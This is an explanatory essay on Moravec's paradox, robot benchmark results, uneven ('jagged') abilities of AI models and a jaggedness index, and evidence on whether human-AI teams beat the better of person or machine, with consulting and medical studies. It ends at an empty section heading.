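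A skill's age cannot fully explain how hard it is for machines. Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange data far faster than people can talk. Erdil adds a second condition, that being better at the skill must have greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. Communication falls short of this condition because being good at it helps an animal little if no others are.

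Erdil also argues that evolution could not have passed on the strength of every connection in a human brain. Recording them all would take about 100 terabytes, and the genome holds less than one gigabyte. Genes can specify how the brain is laid out and how it learns, and each child then learns to walk from experience.

Erdil thinks people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. Picking up a cup looks easy because almost everyone does it equally well, while some mathematicians may be ten times as productive as others. On this account, designers can measure the gap between typical and outstanding people with the same training, and the larger it is, the sooner machines should take over the task.

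The philosopher Michael Polanyi described a different obstacle in 1966: "We can know more than we can tell." People recognise a face without being able to state the rule they use. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and argued that it had protected many jobs from automation, since a programmer cannot write down a rule that nobody can state.

Learning from examples removes that obstacle for some skills, since people can name the faces in photographs without knowing how they recognise them. But the examples have to contain the information the skill depends on. A photograph contains nearly everything a viewer would use to recognise a face, whereas a video of someone turning a stiff key does not show how hard their fingers are pressing.

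### Perception stopped being the hard part

The paradox's claim that perception is hard for machines has largely failed as a forecast. Image recognition improved sharply around 2012, and by 2016 a speech recogniser made about as many errors as professional transcribers. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning before Moravec's book appeared. They lacked the graphics chips that later made deep learning practical.

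Some simple visual tasks remain difficult for machines. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports that 23 language models averaged 100% on addition but did poorly at counting zeros in an image. People may still have to do this kind of counting themselves, but it is a much smaller exception than perception as a whole.

The order in which machines acquired these abilities fits poorly with the evolutionary explanation. Vision is far older than language, yet machines could recognise objects in photographs years before they could write fluent English. Erdil's version allows for this because it also counts how much training data a machine can get, but Erdil does not specify how much weight each factor should have, so it could fit either order. Data does not fully explain the order either, because the web already held an enormous amount of text in 2012, and fluent language models took several more years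 of work on computing power and methods.

### Where the 12% for household robots comes from

The half about movement seems to have held up better. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks, a figure Margondai and colleagues repeat. The tasks are real in that they come from surveys of what people want robots to do, but the homes and robots were simulated.

BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* lists a 12.4% success rate for the winning team in the 2025 contest on test cases it had not seen, or 62 of 500 attempts. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot achieved every goal of the task, so a robot that put away nine of ten toys would have failed. With partial credit, the winners scored 26%.

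In other respects the contest was easier than working in a real home. The winners' report, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), explains that the test used the same 50 tasks and kinds of object as the training data, with the objects and the robot in new starting positions. Teams had 200 demonstrations of each task, recorded by people steering the simulated robot remotely, and the robot could take twice as long as those people had on average.

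The 12% is also out of date. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), who came second in the next contest, give the official results in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*.

| | 2025 contest | 2026 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 | 100, including the earlier 50 |
| Time allowed, compared with the average demonstration | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Winner's success on whole tasks | 12.4% | 48.2% |
| Winner's score with partial credit | 26.0% | 68.3% |

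On the 50 tasks from 2025, the system He and colleagues built completed 38.1% of the published test cases. No team had completed more than 14.4% the year before, so the new tasks were not simply easier.

A general-purpose language model also did well. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 winners returned with an improved version of their robot model but gave 14 tasks to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With partial credit, GPT-6 Astra averaged 64% on those tasks and the team's own model averaged 11%. The team had chosen the tasks because GPT-6 Astra did better on them in trials, so the gap overstates its lead. It was also slow. In a test the paper cites, GPT-6 Astra completed 37% of the 100 tasks but needed over 400 minutes for each, including preparation, while the human demonstrations averaged about six minutes.

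Results from physical robots cover shorter tasks. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained its robots on chores that roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed as a challenge, such as turning a sock inside out and washing a greasy pan. The robots succeeded 52% of the time on average. Holson told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch could do. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a 58% success rate on 12 tabletop tasks, compared with 27% for an earlier model. Researchers set up all these tests themselves, so the results do not show how often a robot would succeed in a stranger's kitchen.

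### Why movement has taken longer

Physical Intelligence explains the paradox as a shortage of data. People do not post instructions for moving an arm to scrub a pan, because everyone can do it without being able to explain how. Someone has to record each example with a robot or a detailed simulation. The 2026 contest supplied 1,950 hours of demonstrations (BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2026), while language models train on billions of pages. To test how much earlier robot data mattered, Physical Intelligence also took a model that had never learned from robots and trained it on the same chores, and it completed none of them.

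But more demonstrations cannot explain most of the progress between the two contests, because both used the same human demonstrations for the 50 tasks they shared. Larchenko and colleagues mainly trained their model for longer. He and colleagues started from a model that had already learned from video and other material, and added recordings of another team's successful robot runs. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 71% of the time on four humanoid-robot tasks without demonstrations, and 91% after studying some. General knowledge can evidently make up for some of the missing movement data.

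Trial and error is harder for robots than for software. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself, but a robot practising washing up breaks plates, and someone has to reset the kitchen. Extra attempts help a great deal when they are easy to make. On one simulated benchmark, GPT-6 Astra's success rate roughly tripled when it could take ten times as many steps, because it noticed its mistakes and tried again. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that physical robots could not easily do the same, because of safety, mechanical limits and the need to act in real time.

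This may also explain why robots can do backflips while many still struggle to climb stairs or fetch a glass of water, a contrast that speakers pointed out at a conference covered by Fortune (2025). A backflip involves little besides the robot's own body and a flat floor, so it should be easier to practise in simulation. Erdil's measure fits the example equally well, since few people can do a backflip and almost everyone can climb stairs.

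**The need for reliability.** Household tasks have many steps, and one mistake can ruin the whole attempt. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the robot cannot recover from an error. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 96% a step it completes 44%, and at 99.5% it completes 90%. The rise from 12% to 48% between the contests could therefore reflect a fairly small improvement in each step, with a much harder improvement needed before people would trust the robot to wash dishes unsupervised.

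He and colleagues provide some evidence that consistency is a large part of the problem. Their system completed 41% of the published test cases in a typical round, but 79.5% when they took the best result for each case from all their evaluations, which included different versions of the system.

Robots need less accuracy at each step if they can recover from errors. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* tested how well a coffee-making robot recovered after mishandling the paper filter. At one step, trying again worked in 14% of cases. Adding a component that took the failed attempt into account raised this to 94%.

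Narayanan argues that the paradox reflects which tasks AI researchers find interesting, and that nobody has properly tested it. A test would take a broad sample of tasks and plot their difficulty for people against their difficulty for machines. Researchers pay attention to tasks such as playing football, which people find easy and machines hard, because they know a solution exists. They also work on tasks such as searching the web, which machines do much better than people, because the results are useful. They seldom discuss measuring the brightness of an image, which is easy for both, or predicting hit songs, which is hard for both. Leaving out these two kinds of task makes it seem that tasks hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa.

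*CogToM* (2026) compared how difficult it is for people and for models to work out what other people think, feel or perceive. It measured how easy a task was for people by how often two human experts agreed. On most tasks, models did well where the experts agreed and worse where they did not, the opposite of what the paradox suggests. But on some tasks, especially those about perception, the experts agreed more than 90% of the time and the models scored only 30% to 80%.

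Selection of examples can explain why the paradox looks more general than it is, but not why machines played championship chess decades before they could reliably pick up the pieces. That difference must have another cause, such as scarce data or costly trials.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Machines should improve soonest at | Machines should improve latest at |
|---|---|---|
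| Evolution, in Erdil's version | Abstract research, software, digital art and parts of management | Plumbing, car repair and surgery |
| Scarce data | Movements that people can record cheaply | Work that depends on touch |
| Costly trials | Skills that robots can practise safely or in simulation | Work with fragile or dangerous things |
| Need for reliability | Short jobs in which a failure costs little | Long jobs with mistakes that nobody can undo |
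| Selection by researchers | No particular kind of task | No particular kind of task |

Erdil made these predictions in December 2024, and the early ones have held up well. Scores on a leading software-engineering test rose from about 60% in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. However, this is not strong evidence for the evolutionary explanation, because a computer can run a program or check a formal proof, which lets developers train a model on millions of automatically checked attempts. Narayanan suggests that the lack of such a check may be what limits AI in law, where nobody can grade millions of arguments quickly and accurately.

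Most of the explanations make the same prediction about surgery, so progress there would not show which is right. Folding laundry is a better test because it requires the dexterity that Erdil expects to resist automation, yet people can record it cheaply and a robot can fail at it repeatedly without harm. Stanford HAI reports that models from Physical Intelligence already fold laundry on several kinds of robot. If robots do this reliably in ordinary homes while AI still cannot do much of a manager's job, the evolutionary ordering will look wrong.

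Moravec's paradox describes programmed machines well, because engineers could automate only what somebody could state as a rule. It is not a law, since machines later learned to recognise images and speech, which people found as easy as before. Its useful part for learning systems is the rule of thumb that machines tend to improve earlier at tasks with many recorded examples or results that are easy to check, and later at tasks where each example or failed attempt takes a lot of time or money.

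This rule can help a designer decide what to test first, but it can't predict when machines will be able to do a task. Narayanan warns that calling robotics a hard problem offers false comfort, since a breakthrough could come as suddenly as it did in image recognition. The hotel has good reason to test a model on its accounts now, because it has years of past invoices and can check the totals. It can test room cleaning later, but a manager who ruled that out because of the 12% figure from 2025 would have missed a fourfold rise within a year.

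## Uneven ability within a single model

A model can do one task well and fail at another of the same kind that people find no harder. The rule of thumb drawn from Moravec's paradox misses this jaggedness because it sorts work into broad kinds, such as bookkeeping or cleaning. A capability list would have the same problem even if models stopped changing, because each entry names a broad ability and a model's results vary widely within it.

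Broad entries are more useful for describing people than machines because people's abilities tend to go together. An employer who has watched someone read an engineering drawing does not test whether they can read a bus timetable. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" in 2024 for systems in which one ability does not reliably imply another. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, reports that Karpathy contrasted them with people, whose knowledge and problem-solving abilities largely improve together from birth to adulthood. Metz also describes a software engineer who told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away. He asked whether to walk or drive, and they advised him to walk.

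### Olympiad gold and clock faces

The best-known illustration of jaggedness, from Stanford HAI, combines results from two different models. Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High had the best score for reading analogue clocks in March 2026, but it read them correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. The comparison therefore shows that AI as a whole is uneven, but not that any one model is.

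Gemini 3.1 Pro is a better example because both results come from one model. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions that combine text with diagrams, charts and tables, it scored 88.2%, within half a point of the best human experts. But *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) found that it read clear images of clocks to within five minutes only 41% of the time. Molmo2-8B, a small model, scored 64%. Reading charts and reading clocks would both come under "perceiving patterns" in the 1951 list.

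The 50.1% comes from ClockBench, a test with 180 clock faces. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, reports that the best model read 13.3% of the clocks correctly when the test appeared in September 2025, and 66.7% a year later. People read 90.7% correctly. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may now be smaller.

The models' mistakes were also much larger than people's. At launch, the median human error was three minutes, while the best model's was an hour. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* notes that the weakest models were off by about three hours, which is what random guessing would produce on a 12-hour dial.

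Some of these errors reflect patterns in the training data. Advertisements almost always show watches set to 10:10, and *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever the clock shows. GPT-5 did so in more than 20% of its answers about photographs of real clocks, although few clocks in the test showed that time. Image generators have the same bias. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 20 current generators for pictures of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, and only 34% of the images had all three times right.

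The entry "perceiving patterns" would still be unreliable if it were narrowed to "reading clocks". In a study that Stanford HAI describes, Fu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models got better at reading familiar styles of clock but still failed on real photographs and on clocks with thinner hands. A list-maker who split the entry again by clock style would have to test each style to know whether the new entries were more uniform.

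### An experiment with consultants

The clock tests show unevenness in models working alone. A 2023 experiment showed how that unevenness can affect people who rely on a model. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, who report the experiment in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), gave some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4, then the most capable model available.

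The experimenters divided the consultants into two groups. One group, of 385 people, developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, from brainstorming to writing a press release. Earlier tests had shown that GPT-4 could do such tasks well from simple instructions.

The other 373 participants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer. The experimenters designed this case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion even with all the material.

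Everyone first did a similar task without AI. They were then randomly assigned to continue without it, use GPT-4, or use GPT-4 with videos and documents on how to use it.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Quality of the shoe answers, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Minutes to reach the last shoe task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Correct recommendation in the brand case | 84% | 71% | 60% |
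| Coherence of that recommendation, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Averaged over the two AI conditions, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the shoe tasks than consultants without it, and worked 25.1% faster. In the brand case, they were right 19 percentage points less often, so the combination did not even achieve augmentation. The trained consultants were right least often, although the difference between them and the untrained consultants with GPT-4 could be due to chance.

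AI also made the recommendations more persuasive, including the wrong ones. The graders who scored coherence did not know the right answer. A manager who also didn't know it, and who judged each recommendation by how well it was argued, could easily have accepted a wrong one.

The consultants were doing work close to their daily jobs, and good performance could help their careers, so the result is strong evidence that even motivated professionals may not notice when a model has reached the limit of its ability. But it can't show how often this happens, because the experiment had only one task of this kind, and the experimenters chose it so that GPT-4 would fail. Ethan Mollick, one of the experimenters, wrote in *Centaurs and Cyborgs* (One Useful Thing) that such a task was hard to find.

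*Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, two and a half years after the first draft, but the results describe GPT-4 as it was in spring 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that a new model may be able to do a task that an earlier one could not. Nobody appears to have published a current model's answer to the brand case. A current model would probably solve it, since models have become much better at combining figures with long documents. Consultants would still have to find out which other cases it gets wrong.

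### An index of jaggedness

In January 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure how jagged a model is. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start by comparing the model with people on each task. If *x* is the model's score, *μ* the average human score and *σ* the standard deviation of human scores, the model's z-score is

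*z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*.

A z-score of 1 means the model is one standard deviation above the human average. Some models score so far above or below people on one task that it would outweigh the rest, so Morris and colleagues clip the scores. With a limit of 3, anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3.

The jaggedness index, *J*, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores. With *n* tasks and a mean score of *m*,

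*J* = √{[(*z*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*zₙ* − *m*)²]/*n*}.

A model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, on every task has a *J* of 0. The highest possible value is 3, for a model at 3 on half the tasks and −3 on the other half.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME is an American mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

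| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, score out of 15 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| AIME 2025, z-score | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1, score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-1, z-score | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index *J* | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5, or 1.99, and its puzzle score is −1.02. Each score is 1.50 away from their mean of about 0.49, so *J* is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's scores are each 0.91 away from their mean of 1.38, so its *J* is 0.91. The index fell because the newer model improved much more at the puzzles than at mathematics. Morris and colleagues interpret the fall as the model's abilities becoming smoother.

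### What two tasks cannot show

Morris and colleagues offer the example only to illustrate the method. With two tasks, *J* is half the gap between the two scores, and adding one more task could reverse the trend.

Suppose the third task is reading clocks, and that people average 90% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Any model that reads fewer than 60% of the clocks correctly then gets the lowest possible score, −3. Both Gemini models scored below 60% on ClockBench. With this task included, *J* would rise from 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model would look more jagged. Because scores are clipped at −3, the rise in the best ClockBench score from 13.3% to 50.1% would not change the index.

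The tests also have ceilings. Full marks give a z-score of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on the puzzles, so Gemini 3 Pro, at 2.29 on AIME, had almost no room left to improve there. A model with full marks on both tests would have a *J* of 0.47, lower than that of either Gemini model. Some of the apparent smoothing is therefore bound to happen as models approach full marks, even if their mathematical ability keeps growing far beyond what AIME can measure.

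The choice of human baseline matters just as much. The AIME average came from contest entrants who had qualified by doing well in an earlier contest, while the puzzle scores came from ordinary adults. If ordinary adults answered an average of half a question correctly on AIME, with a standard deviation of one question, both models' mathematics scores would be clipped to 3. *J* would then change to 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro.

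The index also has the same weakness as a capability list if its categories are too broad. If one category covered both charts and clocks, a model at 2 on charts and −2 on clocks would average 0, the same as a typical person. Morris and colleagues warn that too few categories can conceal such differences but too many make the results unwieldy. Before calculating the index, they draw up a profile that gives the score on each task. A profile is more useful to a designer than *J* because it shows which tasks the model is weak at.

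### Whether the unevenness is shrinking

Many known weak spots have shrunk or disappeared. Leading models had scored under 5% on the harder visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, but Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% by February 2026, according to Stanford HAI. Gemini 4 Carbon has matched the human score on Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, in which AI agents draw the floor plan of a flat from about 20 photographs of its rooms.

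But somebody had already noticed these weaknesses and built tests for them, and developers can train for a test once it exists. Illingworth argues that models improved at clocks for this reason, since anyone can generate as many labelled clock faces as they like. Other weaknesses may go unnoticed. The economist Joshua Gans told Metz, "There are gaps, and we don't always know where the gaps are." Illingworth complains about a weakness that has no such test. Claude recommended starting an always-open chat channel for newsletter subscribers, and called it low maintenance without asking whether Illingworth had the hours to run it. One anecdote cannot show how common such advice is, but a benchmark of clocks or puzzles would not reveal it either.

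Test-makers also keep looking for new gaps. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of game-like puzzles without instructions. An average untrained person can solve them, but at launch no leading system mastered any. Results on new tests exaggerate how uneven models are because test-makers choose tasks that models do badly, while results on old tests understate it because developers have had time to fix the failures.

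Meanwhile, models have kept improving at what they already did best. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's systems went from silver-medal standard in 2024 to gold in 2025. The gap between a model's best and worst abilities can therefore stay the same or grow while the worst ones improve. For dividing work, the worst abilities matter more than the gap. A hotel could safely give its accounts to a model that is brilliant at tax law and merely dependable at copying figures, even though that model is very jagged. A model that is mediocre at both would be a worse choice, despite its lower *J*.

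### Whether tools hide it

Morris and colleagues compare a model without tools to people without tools, though both usually work with them. A tool can completely make up for a weakness, as a calculator does for arithmetic, so designers need to test the whole product that people will use. They also need to know which tools the result depends on, because the weakness will return if someone uses the model without them.

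The software that runs a model can affect its performance as much as a new release does. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public puzzles with the test's official software, and 38.3% with two settings switched on. One setting keeps the model's earlier reasoning available at later steps, and the other condenses a long history to fit in the model's context. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Much of the model's apparent inability to handle new problems was probably a failure to keep track of earlier work.

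This makes it harder to compare models fairly. François Chollet, who created the test, told The Decoder that different settings are acceptable as long as companies clearly report them and their cost (*OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

Models remained uneven even with tools in Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026). The test gave them 161 tasks about scientific images, tools for inspecting the images and running code, and three attempts at each task. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 tasks, or 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one point higher. The models differed more in how consistently they solved tasks than in how many they could solve at least once.

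A remedy also helps only if someone knows it is needed. When Cazzaniga gave the image generators a drawing of a clock dial to copy, the share of images with all three times right rose from 34% to 75%. But a user who assumes any image generator can draw a clock has no reason to supply such a drawing.

### Whether jaggedness is only difference from people

A common objection is that jaggedness is not really a property of models, because people are uneven too. Most people can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, which is a strange gap if the standard is a calculator. Morris and colleagues accept this point and call the concept "inherently anthropocentric". On their definition, a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people is perfectly smooth.

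The objection is a good reason not to treat *J* as a measure of how intelligent or general a model is. It is weaker when the purpose is to divide work between people and models, because the designer then needs to know how the model differs from people. Users tend to expect a model to succeed and fail where a person would, and a designer who knows where it doesn't can warn them or add a check. But the designer should compare the model with the people who would otherwise do the job. For the hotel's accounts, those people are bookkeepers, whose strengths and weaknesses differ from those of the average adult.

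Morris and colleagues hypothesize that very jagged systems may be more likely to complement workers than to replace them, because people would keep a comparative advantage where the model is weak. The consultants' results show one way this could fail. In the brand case, the consultants had the advantage, since most of those without AI found the right answer, but many of those with GPT-4 lost it by relying on the model.

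## Whether a person adds anything when the machine is the better of the two

In the brand case, the people did better than the machine. Designers increasingly face the opposite case, where the machine does better alone and a person checks its answers or makes the final decision. An organisation may want this for accountability or to keep people in practice. But if it expects more accurate results, it is assuming that the person can improve on the machine's results despite doing worse alone.

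### What 106 experiments found

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. They searched for experiments that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Many of the experiments had several conditions or measures, so they gave 370 comparisons in all.

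Some experiments measured accuracy and others error rates or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, adjusted slightly for small samples. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means the team was 2.3 points less accurate than whatever it was compared with.

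| Comparison | Experiments included | Average *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Team with the better of the two alone | All | −0.23 |
| Team with the person alone | All | 0.64 |
| Team with the better of the two alone | Person was better | 0.46 |
| Team with the better of the two alone | AI was better | −0.54 |
| Team with the person alone | AI was better | 0.74 |

On average, the teams achieved augmentation but not complementarity. When the AI was better, they scored 0.74 above the person and 0.54 below the AI, which is roughly a little over halfway from the person's score to the AI's (the standard deviations differ, so the comparison is approximate). The positive result in the third row shows that a weaker AI can help a stronger person, but it is not evidence that a weaker person can help a stronger AI.

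In more than 95% of the systems tested, the AI gave its input and the person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, which is what function allocation usually means. Their average was positive, at 0.22, but with so few results the true figure could plausibly be anything from −0.42 to 0.87.

The results also varied widely. An estimated 97.7% of the variation (a statistic called *I*²) reflected real differences between experiments rather than the luck of who took part, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular workplace. The type of task explained some of the variation. Teams did worse than the better party when choosing among fixed options (−0.27). They did slightly better when producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image (0.19), though that gain could be due to chance.

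Most of these systems were also much simpler than current models, and Margondai and colleagues warn that the averages from these older experiments may not apply to today's AI. *Confirmation bias*, a 2025 paper on supervising AI, points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall effect in either direction, which could have meant that the problem was disappearing.

The synthesis of generative AI experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues released in October 2026 gives little support to that hope. It draws on an almost entirely different set of studies from the first analysis, but the averages are similar. Teams scored 0.53 against people alone and −0.35 against the better of person or machine alone. The margins of error are too wide to show that teams have got worse since the first analysis. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers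 checked only 30 papers at each stage. The synthesis includes only peer-reviewed work, so it probably has few experiments with the newest models.

### Physicians and language models

The best-known result comes from an experiment in late 2023, in which Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

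The physicians' median diagnostic score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the physicians. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 through repeated trials, while the physicians wrote their own, and 29 of the 50 used language models less than once a month. GPT-4's score also comes from only three runs through six cases. It scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, with a margin of error from 2 to 30 points.

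In a follow-up trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians answered questions about managing patients. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, GPT-4 raised the physicians' scores this time, but those using it took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

Later trials mostly repeat this second pattern. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but did not clearly beat the AI alone. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, describes a study in which doctors who gave a second opinion after ChatGPT beat both ChatGPT alone and unaided doctors. Doctors who gave their opinion first did worse than ChatGPT alone. If this is the same trial,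 the two accounts conflict on whether doctors working with the AI beat the AI alone.

An August 2026 study of skin conditions shows in more detail where a team falls short. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the physicians saw the answer from an AI called CORA, along with the medical sources it cited, and could change their own. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

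Chanda and colleagues present this as a benefit of the AI, and it is clearly augmentation. But their counts also let us calculate how often CORA itself was right.

| First answers, 736 in all | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong | 171 | 44 |

CORA was right 644 times (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored about 5 points higher by accepting every answer it gave.

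They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where only they had been right, and so improved on CORA there. But they also kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where only CORA was right, and in six other cases they abandoned a right answer that CORA shared. They ended up with 36 fewer correct answers than CORA alone.

Overreliance, which means accepting a machine's wrong answers, cannot explain this shortfall, because someone who accepts every answer scores exactly as well as the machine. A team does worse than the machine only when people reject its correct answers or make them worse. Overreliance instead makes the team miss chances to do better than the machine, as in the 17 cases where physicians gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one.

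The two mistakes are hard to reduce together. When physicians thought a source supported CORA's correct answer, they switched to it 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians kept their own right answers in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. Showing sources could therefore make physicians more willing to follow the AI whether it is right or wrong.

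These were exam questions, and a physician treating a patient may know things that no exam question includes. But Llama-4 Scout was far from the strongest model available, and CORA scored 93% on a larger set of similar questions when it ran on GPT-5. A physician reviewing that version would have had fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overrule by mistake.

The pattern extends beyond medicine and beyond choosing among fixed options. Kahn describes a study of beauty advertisements in which those made entirely by AI did best, raising the share of people who clicked by 19%. Advertisements made by people and then edited by AI did worse than advertisements made by people alone, so that combination did not achieve even augmentation. The researchers did not test having people edit the AI's work.

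### Two thresholds

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically when AI should advise a person and when it should act alone. In the model, a person and an AI each see some of the clues to an unknown quantity, and whichever has more clues is more able. The AI tells the person its estimate. The person knows how reliable the estimate is, but treats it as independent evidence even though it is partly based on clues the person has already used. The paper calls this correlation neglect.

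An adaptation of their medical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and that a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. After two independent flags it is 83.1%, so the second opinion adds a lot. But if both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%, though a doctor who counts the shadow twice will believe it is 83.1%.

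In the general model, let *h* be the person's ability, *a* the AI's ability, and *k* what everyone knows beforehand. Let *λ* be the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The average squared errors are

- 1/(*k* + *h*) for the person alone,
- 1/(*k* + *a*) for the AI alone,
- 1/(*k* + *h* + *a*) + 2*λa*/(*k* + *h* + *a*)² for the person with the AI's advice.

If the person and the AI share no clues, *λ* is zero and the last term disappears, so the advised person does better than either the person or the AI alone. The more clues they share, the larger that term becomes. Setting these errors equal gives two thresholds for the AI's ability. The table gives them for *k* = *h* = 1, so an ability of 2 means the AI has twice as many clues as the person.

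| Share of the AI's clues the person already has | Advice helps the person when the AI's ability is above | AI should act alone when its ability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 2.56 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the person and the AI share 60% of their clues, advice from an AI with less than 0.4 times the person's ability makes the person's decisions worse, because it repeats more than it adds. Between 0.4 and 1.21 times, the person deciding with the AI's advice does best. Above 1.21, the AI should decide alone. The range in which combining them works best shrinks as they share more clues, and disappears at 75%.

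The upper threshold is above 1 in every row but the last, so an AI being somewhat better than the person is not enough reason to replace them. In the model, automation is better only because people misuse the AI's advice. A person who reasoned flawlessly would count each clue once and improve on any AI that lacked even one of their clues.

Amin and colleagues also argue that the overlap should stay roughly constant as AI improves, provided the AI keeps drawing on the same kinds of information. A radiologist and an AI that both see only the scan will still overlap heavily after the AI is upgraded. Better models would then eventually cross the upper threshold unless people learned to use them better. A designer could raise that threshold by giving the person and the AI different information, or by training the AI to predict what people tend to miss.

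Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real workplaces to future work, so a hospital cannot yet tell which row applies to it. The model also treats the person's time as free and includes only one kind of mistake. Margondai and colleagues cite a study of radiologists who did treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own, but who also gave it too little weight. Many of the physicians using CORA also seem to have given its answers too little weight, since they kept wrong answers after seeing right ones.

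### How overestimating a stronger AI can erase its benefit

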